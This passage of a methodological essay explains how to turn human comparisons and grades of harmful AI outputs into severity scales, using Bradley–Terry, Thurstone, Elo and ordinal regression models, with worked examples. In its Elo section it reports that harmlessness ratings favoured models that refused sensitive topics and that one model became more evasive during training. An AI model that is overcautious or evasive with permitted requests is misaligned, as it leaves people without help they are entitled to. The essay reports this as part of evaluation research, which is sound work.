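Most of the conflict involved ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising because about 80% of the answers got a grade above 4 and many got a 7. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of the 41.5% in which both produced a winner. But people who use the same format also disagree a lot. When four people compared the same answers, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when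 only one side called a tie. The answers in the conflicting pairs were also closer in quality. The headline figure therefore reflects close pairs and bunched grades more than a deep conflict between the formats.

Some of the conflict between comparisons and grades was real, though. In one example, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those grading the answers marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions. Similarly, an annotator who reads D alone may check it against the rubric, while one who reads it beside C may just notice that D sounds more professional.

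The choice of format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on grades, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the chatbot. When people judged the results by comparisons, the comparison-trained model improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the grade-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by grades, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A team that trains and evaluates on the same format may overestimate its progress.

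Later work has looked mostly at LLM judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave both answers in a pair nearly the same score, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When forced to pick the better answer, they often picked a different one if asked again. A single pick can therefore mislead, but if a team repeats the question, a split near 50:50 correctly places the two outputs close together.

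Repeating comparisons doesn't correct a consistent preference for something irrelevant. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that comparisons amplify small differences in tone or style. If two answers are equally dangerous and every annotator picks the ruder one, the scale will show a large gap in danger that does not exist. Allowing ties helps, as does asking about one specific thing, such as the worst plausible injury.

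### Grades that depend on the other answers

A number from 0 to 3 can be a rank even when it looks like a grade. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, took prompts likely to trigger harmful answers from an existing set of chatbot conversations and gave them to three small models, Mistral, MPT and StableLM, each with about 7 billion parameters. Seventeen pairs of graduate students judged the three answers to each prompt, and 984 prompts remained after the researchers removed incomplete cases.

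The students gave harmless answers a 0 and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful). The instructions did not allow ties. Harm covered discrimination, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, leaks of personal information, and bullying. The researchers left out false information because checking facts was too difficult, so all four medicine answers would probably have received a 0.

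The 0 has a fixed meaning, but the other numbers do not. Suppose students used the same format for wrong doses.

| Answers shown together | Numbers given | What "1" means |
|---|---|---|
| A, a reworded A, and B | 0, 0, 1 | The most harmful of the set: stomach pain |
| C, D, and an answer with ten times the safe dose | 1, 2, 3 | The least harmful of the set: days in hospital |

B and C both get a 1. If C had appeared with A and B instead, it would have got a 2. Because ties are banned, C and D must also be ranked differently, even though they recommend the same dose.

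Atil and colleagues noticed the problem in their own data and concluded that they could not use correlations or Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, because both assume that a given number always means the same thing. They still report average grades (1.01 for Mistral and MPT, 0.80 for StableLM), which rely on the same assumption. The share of harmful answers is easier to defend because it depends only on whether a grade is 0. By this measure too, StableLM is the least harmful, at 49%, compared with 58% for Mistral and 61% for MPT.

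To measure agreement, the researchers used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the tops of two ranked lists:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …),

where A_d is the share of answers that the two lists have in common among their first d. A small p gives more weight to the top of the lists. The researchers set p close to 1 so that all depths count about equally, and for a list of three the result is then roughly the plain average of A₁, A₂ and A₃. Two experts, who were also authors of the paper, judged five prompts from each student pair. On these 85 prompts, the overlap between students and experts was 0.66.

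An RBO of 0.66 is hard to interpret because RBO does not correct for chance agreement. Suppose two people call all three answers harmful and rank them in opposite orders. Their first choices differ, their top two have one answer in common, and their top three are the same, so they score (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Two people who rank all three answers at random average 0.67. Many lists in the study were shorter because harmless answers had no rank, so the chance level there was different, and Atil and colleagues do not report it.

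The overlaps are more informative when compared with one another. On the same 85 prompts, students agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an overlap of 0.67) about as much as with the experts, while the experts agreed with Sonnet less (0.57). Across the whole set, three large language models agreed more with one another (0.70 to 0.79) than with the students (0.53 to 0.60). The models also labeled fewer answers harmful than people did.

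Asking the students to first grade each answer against a fixed rubric and then rank the harmful ones would have avoided most of this trouble.

### Asking for grades and comparisons

In OpenAI's evaluation of safe-completions, the training method described earlier, the same people both rated and compared answers. Yuan and colleagues showed reviewers two anonymous answers side by side, in random order. Reviewers first graded the safety of each from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) according to the risk of enabling harm, using their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's content policy. They then chose the more helpful answer, and finally the one that better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm.

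The grades measure the level of safety, and GPT-5 received the worst grade half as often as o3. The pairwise choices give a finer comparison of helpfulness. GPT-5 won 56% of the pairs, o3 won 32%, and the rest were ties.

This design is sensible for evaluating a product but less useful for building a severity scale, because the reviewers never chose which of the two answers was less safe. The published averages and shares of safe answers imply that at least six in ten answers from each model got a 3. The grades cannot separate those answers, but a direct comparison of safety might have. The question about balance does not provide that comparison, since a reviewer may prefer an answer just because it is more helpful. Showing the answers side by side may also affect the grades, if a borderline answer looks safer next to a terrible one. Having annotators grade each output alone before they see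 any pairs would avoid this.

Comparisons can also provide some information about how severe the outputs are. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, let listeners answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of choosing a voice. A severity study could similarly offer "both harmless" and "both dangerous". These options reintroduce differences in strictness, since annotators may draw the line for "dangerous" in different places, so they need anchors, as grades do.

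Grading everything first is often cheaper. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons but are poor at ordering items that lie close together. A team can therefore grade all outputs once, then use comparisons to order those with the same or neighbouring grades. Including some anchors from the rubric in these comparisons links the resulting order to the rubric's levels.

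### Choosing the pairs

Comparisons can place outputs on a single scale only if they link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs. Suppose annotators compare the medicine answers only with each other, and the answers to a question about fraud only with each other. Adding 10 to every fraud answer's score then changes no predicted comparison, so we can't tell from the data whether the worst fraud answer is more severe than D. Data for training reward models often has this gap, because annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt.

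A single link between the groups is enough in principle, but in practice it leaves far too much uncertainty. If 7 of 10 annotators call one fraud answer worse than C, the estimated gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85 logits, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 2.2. That uncertainty affects every comparison between the two groups. Several links, at both mild and severe levels, are much safer. Links between kinds of harm also require a question that makes sense for both. "Which could cause the worse injury?" does not work for fraud, for example. If the team can't find a question that works for both, it should keep two scales.

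Within a group, comparing two outputs that are close on the scale usually provides more information than comparing two that are far apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides p(1 − p) of information about the distance between two outputs, where p is the probability that annotators call the first output worse. The positions used earlier (A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 4) give the following values.

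| Pair | Distance in logits | p | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally severe outputs | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| A and D | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

Comparing two equal outputs once would teach us as much as comparing A with D about 14 times. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), for example, used many pairs of captioned images that differed greatly in quality, so its eight annotators were unanimous or nearly so in most cases. Unanimous votes show strong agreement about which item is better, but they reveal very little about how much better it is.

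Most research on how many comparisons a scale needs comes from education, where assessors compare pieces of students' work. These studies usually measure scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. Across 49 assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), which analysed 101 datasets, concludes that ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient, but recommends aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Other researchers suggest 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations. At ten comparisons per output, scaling 1,000 AI outputs requires 5,000 judgements, because each judgement covers two outputs.

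These figures are only a starting point for severity, because reliability depends on how much the items differ in severity. Ten comparisons may be enough for outputs that range from harmless to lethal, but too few for a hundred variants of answer B.

Adaptive pairing may reduce the number of comparisons needed. A program updates its score estimates as judgements come in and pairs outputs with similar estimates, so annotators spend less time on obvious cases. Adaptive studies have reported reliabilities as high as 0.97. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this method can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

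For example, suppose eight outputs are equally severe and annotators choose between them by tossing a coin. Four outputs win the first round by luck. The program then pairs winners with winners, so after three rounds one output has three wins, two of them against outputs that had also won every earlier comparison. The model raises an output's score more for beating a high-scoring opponent, so the effects of luck accumulate. The program also avoids comparing outputs at the top with those at the bottom, which would be most likely to expose the mistake. As a result, the scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences in severity.

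Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested for the same inflation with real examiners. The data, described in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, came from 150 English essays by school students. One set of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another random pairs. The random pairs gave a reliability of 0.72, yet their scores correlated slightly better with outside measures than the adaptive scores did.

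A severity study can still use adaptive pairing to save effort if it doesn't estimate reliability from the same pairs. It can set aside some random pairs and check how well the scores predict their results. Or it can compare each new output with anchors whose scores were fixed by earlier judgements, choosing the anchors closest to the output's current estimated score. Tests of this second method in education suggest that it keeps most of the efficiency without inflating reliability, because a lucky win can no longer raise the opponent's score.

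## Computing a scale from pairwise comparisons

Once annotators have picked the worse output in enough pairs, a statistical model can turn their choices into scores. The oldest method for this comes from Thurstone (1927), *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, which measured how serious people consider different offences. Thurstone paired each of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, forgery and homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even when the two seemed equal. Some students in a trial run hadn't known all the terms, so he also handed out short definitions.

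Like the scales described earlier, Thurstone's puts two offences further apart when a larger majority agrees on which is worse. He added that it measures how serious people judge an offence to be, and may be quite wrong as a measure of the damage the offence does.

Vagrancy ranked as the least serious offence, so Thurstone set its score to zero. All four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence. When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% called homicide worse, but rape got the higher score because it scored higher against the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought this reversal might be due to chance, which is possible because the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 50% to 62%. Two AI outputs can also be scored in the opposite order from their direct comparison, because each score depends on every comparison the output takes part in.

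### From noisy impressions to probabilities

Thurstone assumed that the same offence seems a little worse on some occasions than on others. Applied to AI outputs, an annotator's impression of output i is

xᵢ = sᵢ + eᵢ,

where sᵢ is the output's position on the scale and eᵢ is a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σᵢ. The annotator calls i worse than k whenever xᵢ is larger than xₖ. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so

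P(i worse than k) = Φ((sᵢ − sₖ) / √(σᵢ² + σₖ² − 2rσᵢσₖ)).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and r is the correlation between the two errors. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone gives two reasons why r might not be zero. An annotator in a generous mood finds both outputs milder than usual, which makes r positive. A terrible output can make the one beside it look better, which makes r negative.

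If every pair had its own r, there would be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore worked through five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every output the same σ. The denominator is then the same for every pair and can serve as the unit of the scale. In that unit, two outputs are 1.28 apart if 90% of judgments favor one of them, and 0.13 apart if 55% do.

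To check the fit, he estimated a separate σ for each offence. Seduction had a score of 2.273 and a σ of 0.438, while forgery had a score of 1.562 and a σ of 0.613. The gap of 0.711 divided by √(0.438² + 0.613²) is 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. With 266 students, chance shifts a proportion near one half by about 3 points, so an occasional miss of that size among 171 pairs is not alarming.

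The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(i worse than k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sₖ)) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πₖ), where πᵢ = e^sᵢ.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model can also be derived from noisy impressions of the items being compared. If the errors in those impressions follow an extreme value distribution, which is lopsided, instead of a normal one, their differences follow the logistic curve.

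Another approach starts from the Bradley–Terry model's rule that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds are 4 to 1 that annotators call C worse than B, and 2 to 1 that they call D worse than C, then the odds must be 8 to 1 that they call D worse than B. This condition is stronger than transitivity, which only requires D to be worse than B.

Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give almost the same results in practice. The logistic curve has somewhat heavier tails, so the models differ most in how often they predict that raters will choose the lower-scoring of two outputs that are far apart on the scale. For outputs four logits apart, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 18 such choices in 1,000, and a Thurstone model scaled to match it near the middle predicts about 9. Few severity studies collect enough comparisons of such pairs to tell which model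 is right.

### Scoring three medicine answers

Suppose annotators compare answers B, C and D, with ten comparisons for each pair. They call C worse than B 8 times, D worse than C 7 times, and D worse than B 9 times. If each comparison counts as a "win" for the answer judged worse, B has 2 + 1 = 3 wins, C has 8 + 3 = 11, and D has 7 + 9 = 16.

Maximum likelihood looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

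ln L = Σ wᵢₖ · ln P(i worse than k),

where wᵢₖ is the number of times that annotators called i worse than k, and the sum runs over both directions of every pair. Setting its slope for each output to zero gives a simple condition. The number of wins that the model predicts for an output must equal the number it actually had.

With all three scores at 0, the model gives each answer an even chance in every comparison, so it predicts 10 wins for each. D won 16 and B only 3, so D's score has to rise relative to the others and B's has to fall. Only the differences between scores matter, so a computer can keep B at 0 and adjust the other two. It stops at about 1.38 for C and 2.22 for D.

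| Answer | Score | Predicted wins | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2.02 against C + 0.98 against D = 3 | 3 |
| C | 1.38 | 7.98 against B + 3.02 against D = 11 | 11 |
| D | 2.22 | 9.02 against B + 6.98 against C = 16 | 16 |

The predicted probabilities are 0.80 for calling C worse than B, 0.70 for D over C, and 0.90 for D over B, very close to the observed shares. The conditions fix only each answer's total, so they don't guarantee such a close match. The match is close here because the data follow the rule about odds almost exactly. The observed odds along the chain, 8 to 2 and 7 to 3, multiply to 9.3 to 1, and the direct comparison gives 9 to 1.

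Thurstone's Case V gives nearly the same results. His method converts the shares into normal distances and averages them, which puts C at 0.81 and D at 1.31 and gives predicted probabilities of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.90. The scale values are smaller because his unit is about 1.7 times as long as a logit.

When every pair is compared the same number of times, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on the totals. Suppose annotators had instead called C worse than B 7 times, D worse than C 6 times, and D worse than B all 10 times. The totals would still be 3, 11 and 16, so the scores would be identical, even though the predictions would fit every pair less well. A team should therefore compare the predicted and observed shares for every pair, as Thurstone did. For the same reason, circular judgements can produce equal scores, so the scores alone don't reveal them.

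### How certain the scores are

The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the study. Measured from B, the standard error is about 0.67 for C and 0.75 for D. The 95% interval for C, its score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 0.1 to 2.7. This barely excludes zero, B's score, so the evidence that C is worse than B only just meets the 95% threshold. With counts this small, the intervals are approximate.

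The gap between D and C is 2.22 − 1.38 = 0.84. The errors in the two scores are related because both scores are distances from B. If B happened to do unusually badly in this sample, C and D would both look too severe. The covariance of the two estimates, which measures this shared error, is 0.32. The gap's variance is therefore 0.45 + 0.56 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.37, and its standard error is 0.61. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of √(0.67² + 0.75²) = 1.0, which is too large.

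That gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.0. The true share of annotators who would call D worse than C could be anywhere from 41% to 88%, so 30 comparisons are too few to tell which is worse. If the shares stayed the same, the team would need about twice as many.

The ten direct comparisons of C and D alone give a gap of ln(7/3) = 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. The twenty comparisons with B add an indirect estimate of ln(9/1) − ln(8/2) = 0.81, with a much larger standard error of 1.32. The model effectively weights the two estimates by their precision, which reduces the standard error only to 0.61. The extra comparisons add little because B is so mild that most annotators make the same choice whether they see it beside C or D.

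### When the fit breaks down

Suppose the team adds answer A, and nobody calls it worse than any other answer. Lowering A's score always makes the data more probable, so the best score is minus infinity. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* describes the opposite case, in which an item wins all its comparisons and gets a score of plus infinity. The general condition for finite scores, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Ford (1957), is that however one splits the outputs into two groups, each group must contain an output that has won at least once against an output in the other. If this condition holds, a unanimous pair doesn't make any score infinite. In the variant above, D beat B 10 times out of 10, but the scores were still finite because B sometimes beat C and C sometimes beat D.

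Unanimous comparisons are a common problem in scaling severity because the range is so wide. Trynes (1993) had 78 students and soldiers in New Zealand compare ten crimes, from murder to possession and use of cannabis. So many pairs were unanimous or nearly unanimous that she had to use a version of Thurstone's method designed for incomplete data. In the original method, even one unanimous pair is a problem, because a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite distance.

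*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proposes one repair, which is to add a small number of imaginary wins in both directions to every pair that annotators compared. Another is to start from a prior, a probability distribution that makes extreme scores unlikely before any data are seen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the two methods are closely related, because the most probable scores under a prior are the same as maximum likelihood scores with a penalty on extreme values.

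The size of the penalty can substantially change the estimated distance between two outputs. If annotators call D worse than A in all ten comparisons and there is no other evidence, adding half a win each way puts them ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.0 logits apart. Adding a tenth of a win puts them ln(10.1/0.1) = 4.6 apart. The judgements show that D is a lot worse, but the analyst's choice of penalty determines how much worse. A team that needs to measure the distance should add outputs of intermediate severity, so that annotators sometimes disagree about neighbouring ones.

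A prior can also hide a missing link between groups of outputs, such as the medicine and fraud answers discussed earlier. If no comparisons link the groups, a fit without a prior has no unique solution, but a fit with a normal prior centred on zero still produces a full set of scores. The prior makes the average score of each group exactly zero, so fraud answers and medicine answers appear equally severe on average. An analyst should check that the comparisons connect all the outputs before adding a prior.

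The standard errors also assume that the judgements are independent. If five annotators judge each medicine pair twice and repeat their first answer every time, the ten comparisons contain only five independent judgements, and the standard error of the gap between D and C is 0.86 rather than 0.61. Counting the six pairs from a ranking of four outputs as six separate judgements violates the same assumption. Researchers can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole annotators, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of annotators with all their judgements and refitting the model. This works poorly with five annotators, and no method can make up for having only one, because her judgements show only how severe the outputs seem to her.

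Thurstone's derivation has a similar weakness, as he admitted. It starts from one person repeating the same judgement several hundred times, but his data came from 266 people who each judged a pair once. He thought the derivation could safely be extended to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Annotators who disagree about whether a lie matters when the dose is equally wrong would be split in this way.

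### Ties and rankings

Thurstone's students had to guess when two offences seemed equal, but many studies let annotators declare a tie. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties. One simple solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does when ranking AI models by how well they analyse harmful memes. Another is to discard ties, but this exaggerates the differences between items. If annotators call D worse 7 times and C worse 3 times, and declare 10 ties, the gap between C and D on the scale is ln(7/3) = 0.85 without the ties and ln(12/8) = 0.41 with half-wins.

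It is usually better to model ties directly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) cites two classic ways of doing this. In the model by Rao and Kupper (1967), annotators name a worse output only if the difference they perceive is large enough:

P(i worse than k) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπₖ),

where a larger θ means more ties and θ = 1 means none. A tie takes whatever probability is left over. Davidson (1970) instead treats a tie as a third option with a weight of its own:

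P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπₖ) / (πᵢ + πₖ + ν√(πᵢπₖ)),

where ν controls how common ties are. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that annotators will declare a tie a third of the time when two outputs are equally severe. They differ for outputs that are far apart.

| Gap in logits | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.84 (C and D) | 29% | 31% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |

Davidson's model is convenient because the choices that are not ties still follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But it seems implausible that one annotator in eight would call a harmless answer and a dangerous one equally severe, unless some annotators aren't reading the answers. If the data include pairs that are far apart on the scale, the number of ties among them can show which of the two models fits better. Modelling ties doesn't prevent infinite scores. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of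 maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for determining which estimates exist.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator first picks the worst output of the whole set, then the worst of those left, and so on. At each step the probability of picking an output is its π divided by the sum of the π values still in play. The medicine scores give π values of about 1 for B, 4.0 for C and 9.2 for D, so the probability of the order D, C, B is

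9.2 / (9.2 + 4.0 + 1) × 4.0 / (4.0 + 1) = 0.52.

This rests on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The axiom is doubtful for sets that contain near-copies. Suppose a team adds D′, a slight rewording of D. When annotators compare only C and D, they call C worse about 30% of the time. When they compare C, D and D′, the model predicts that they will pick C as the worst only 4.0 / (4.0 + 9.2 + 9.2) = 18% of the time. But an annotator who finds C worse than D should also find it worse than a copy of D, so the real share should stay near 30%. AI models often produce several versions of one answer, so teams that collect rankings should avoid putting near-copies in the same set.

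### Elo scores

AI developers often report comparisons as Elo scores, named after the rating system for chess players. The formula for a win is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with 400 / ln 10 ≈ 174 Elo points to the logit. The original system differs in how it computes the scores. After each comparison it updates the two ratings involved,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability),

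where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. This is an online method, meaning that it processes each comparison once, as it arrives, and doesn't need to store the earlier ones.

Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose C and D both start at 1000 and K is 32. Over their ten comparisons, D finishes 43 points ahead if its seven wins come first, and 127 points ahead if C's three wins come first. Maximum likelihood puts D 147 points ahead in any order.

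Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. The severity of a fixed text doesn't change, so researchers measuring it have no reason to weight recent comparisons more heavily. Chen and colleagues switched from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit for this reason. Many scores that researchers call "Elo" are maximum likelihood estimates multiplied by 174.

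### Elo scores for harmlessness

The best-known early use of such scores for harm was in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and tried to provoke harmful responses. At each turn both models responded, the worker picked one response, and the conversation continued from it. Each pick counted as a win for the model that wrote the response. The researchers discarded picks that workers were unsure about and fitted the scores by maximum likelihood.

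Each score describes a whole model, which produced many responses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which uses the same kind of score, states that workers prefer one model's responses to another's 64% of the time when the first model is 100 points ahead. That holds for these workers, with these instructions, in this kind of conversation. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on about 320 test comparisons covering both helpfulness and harmlessness.

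Bai and colleagues also warned that the gaps may not add up. If one model is two logits ahead of a second, and the second is two logits ahead of a third, they would expect the first to be less than four logits ahead of the third. Successive choices in one conversation are probably not independent, because they share a worker and a history, so a standard error that treats them as independent is likely to be too small.

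Researchers have chosen different reference points for these scores. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, gave 0 to the model from which its main training runs started, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) gave 1000 to Alpaca-7B. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), which used an AI model to score responses for traits such as a desire for power, gave 0 to a fixed response, "I can't help you with that." This choice is more useful because any reader can look at that response and know what a score of zero means.

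The gap between two models' harmlessness scores may have little to do with harm and more to do with the instructions given to workers. In the first study, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured models that refused to discuss anything sensitive. For *Constitutional AI*, it told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open response when both were similarly harmless. The gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be helpful and harmless was then much smaller. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new instructions, although they had also recruited different workers. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* reports a comparable result from 1931. Thurstone asked 240 children to compare 13 kinds of delinquency, showed them a film about a gambler about a week later, and got a different scale when they repeated the comparisons.

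Under the new instructions, two models that did no harm could receive very different scores. If one model refuses every dangerous request in a single sentence, and another refuses and explains why, workers might prefer the second 90% of the time, which would put it 382 points ahead in "harmlessness". *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* reports a milder case, in which a model's harmlessness score fell as it became more evasive during training, because workers had instructions to penalize evasiveness.

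*Constitutional AI* also measured harmfulness without comparisons. In an earlier project, workers had each talked to one model and rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made it say something harmful. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 prompts. By this measure, the model trained to be both helpful and harmless became steadily less harmful during training. But its harmlessness Elo score fell later in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

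Unlike the Elo scores, the 0 to 4 ratings give a level of harm, but *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that workers may differ in how they use the grades.

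## Computing a scale from graded ratings

When annotators use the same grades differently, an output's average grade depends partly on who graded it. Ordinal regression, a family of models for ordered grades, can jointly estimate each annotator's strictness and each output's severity. It also estimates the distances between grades instead of assuming they are equal.

### The cumulative logit model

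In the cumulative logit model, the log-odds that annotator j gives output i at least grade k are

ln(P(grade ≥ k) / P(grade < k)) = θᵢ + sⱼ − τₖ.

Here θᵢ is the severity of the output, its position on the latent scale. The annotator's strictness, sⱼ, is 0 for an average annotator and positive for a strict one. The threshold for grade k is τₖ. When θᵢ + sⱼ equals τₖ, the log-odds are 0, so the annotator is equally likely to give a grade below k or a grade of at least k. Grades from 0 to 3 need only three thresholds, because every output gets at least a 0.

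Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0.5 and 2. An average annotator will then probably give an output at least a 1 if it lies above −1, at least a 2 if it lies above 0.5, and a 3 if it lies above 2. For a lenient annotator with s = −1, the thresholds are one logit higher, at 0, 1.5 and 3. If grade 2 covered a wider range of harm than grade 1, the last two fitted thresholds would be further apart than the first two.

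Suppose a lenient annotator grades an output with θ = 1, and a strict one (s = +1) grades a milder output with θ = 0.2. The mean grade is the sum of the probabilities of reaching grades 1, 2 and 3.

| Output and annotator | θ + s | P(≥ 1) | P(≥ 2) | P(≥ 3) | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More severe output, lenient annotator | 0 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| Milder output, strict annotator | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
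| More severe output, average annotator | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| Milder output, average annotator | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.34 |

The raw means of 1.23 and 1.88 put the two outputs in the wrong order, since an average annotator would have ranked them the other way around.

In this model, a change in severity or strictness is assumed to shift the log-odds by the same amount at every threshold, which is called the proportional-odds assumption. For example, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of a rating of at least 1 by 2.72, and does the same to the odds of at least 2 and the odds of a 3.

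Annotators can easily violate the assumption that a single strictness value describes each person. Suppose one annotator gives at least a 1 to 90% of outputs but a 3 to only 5%, while a colleague gives at least a 1 to 70% of the same outputs and a 3 to 15%. The first annotator is stricter about small faults and more lenient about big ones. A single strictness value would make the two look almost alike, and the model would predict both people's grades badly. An analyst can instead estimate a separate set of thresholds for each annotator, but this means three numbers per person instead of one, which requires more grades.

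### Separating strictness from severity

The grades in the example depend only on the sum θ + s. A sum of 1.2 could come from a mild output and a strict annotator, or from a severe output and an average annotator. As long as the two annotators have no outputs in common, directly or through other annotators, collecting more grades cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Outputs graded by both annotators let the model separate strictness from severity. Suppose both annotators also grade a set of outputs with θ = 0.5. The lenient annotator's grades average 0.97 and the strict one's average 2.03. Since the outputs are the same, the difference must come from the annotators, and the model converts it into a strictness gap of 2 logits. In the original example, the milder output's sum was 1.2 higher. Subtracting the 2-logit strictness gap leaves −0.8, the true difference in severity (0.2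 − 1).

This correction needs many shared outputs. With these thresholds, ten shared outputs give the strictness gap a standard error of about 0.8, as large as the difference in severity the team is trying to detect. Halving that error takes about 40 shared outputs. The problem is smaller in a study with many annotators, because each output's score combines several people's ratings and the errors in their estimated strictness partly cancel.

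If an annotator gives every output a 3, the best estimate of that person's strictness is infinite. The usual remedy is to assume that strictness follows a normal distribution across annotators and to estimate its spread from the data. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, especially for people who graded only a few outputs.

### When a plain mean misleads

Most researchers skip all of this and use a metric model, which treats the grades as equally spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales (grades such as "agree" and "strongly agree"), and every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. They showed that this can produce false alarms, where the means differ but the underlying positions don't. It can also hide real differences or even reverse them.

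Even when strictness plays no part, any of these errors can occur if two groups differ in spread. For example, suppose the perceived severity of outputs from each of four invented AI models follows a normal distribution, and annotators grade the outputs with the thresholds used above. This is an ordered-probit model, the kind Liddell and Kruschke recommend, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

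| AI model | Mean severity | Standard deviation | Mean grade | Share graded 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.97 | 16% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5% |
| 4 | −0.32 | 1 | 0.97 | 1% |

Models 1 and 2 have the same mean severity but different mean grades, so comparing their grades falsely suggests a difference in severity. Models 2 and 4 have the same mean grade despite different mean severities. Model 3 has a higher mean severity than model 2 but a lower mean grade.

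The error arises because the scale stops at 0. Model 2's outputs are spread widely in both directions. Those far below the first threshold still get a 0, so they can't pull the mean down, while those far above it get a 2 or a 3 and push it up. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't reduce such errors.

For harm, though, the plain mean may be more useful. Model 2 produces an output of the worst grade about one time in six, and model 3 about one time in 200. Few people would call model 3 more dangerous because its mean on the latent scale is higher. The reversal is an error only if the question is about mean severity. A team that cares about rare disasters should also look at the share of outputs at each grade.

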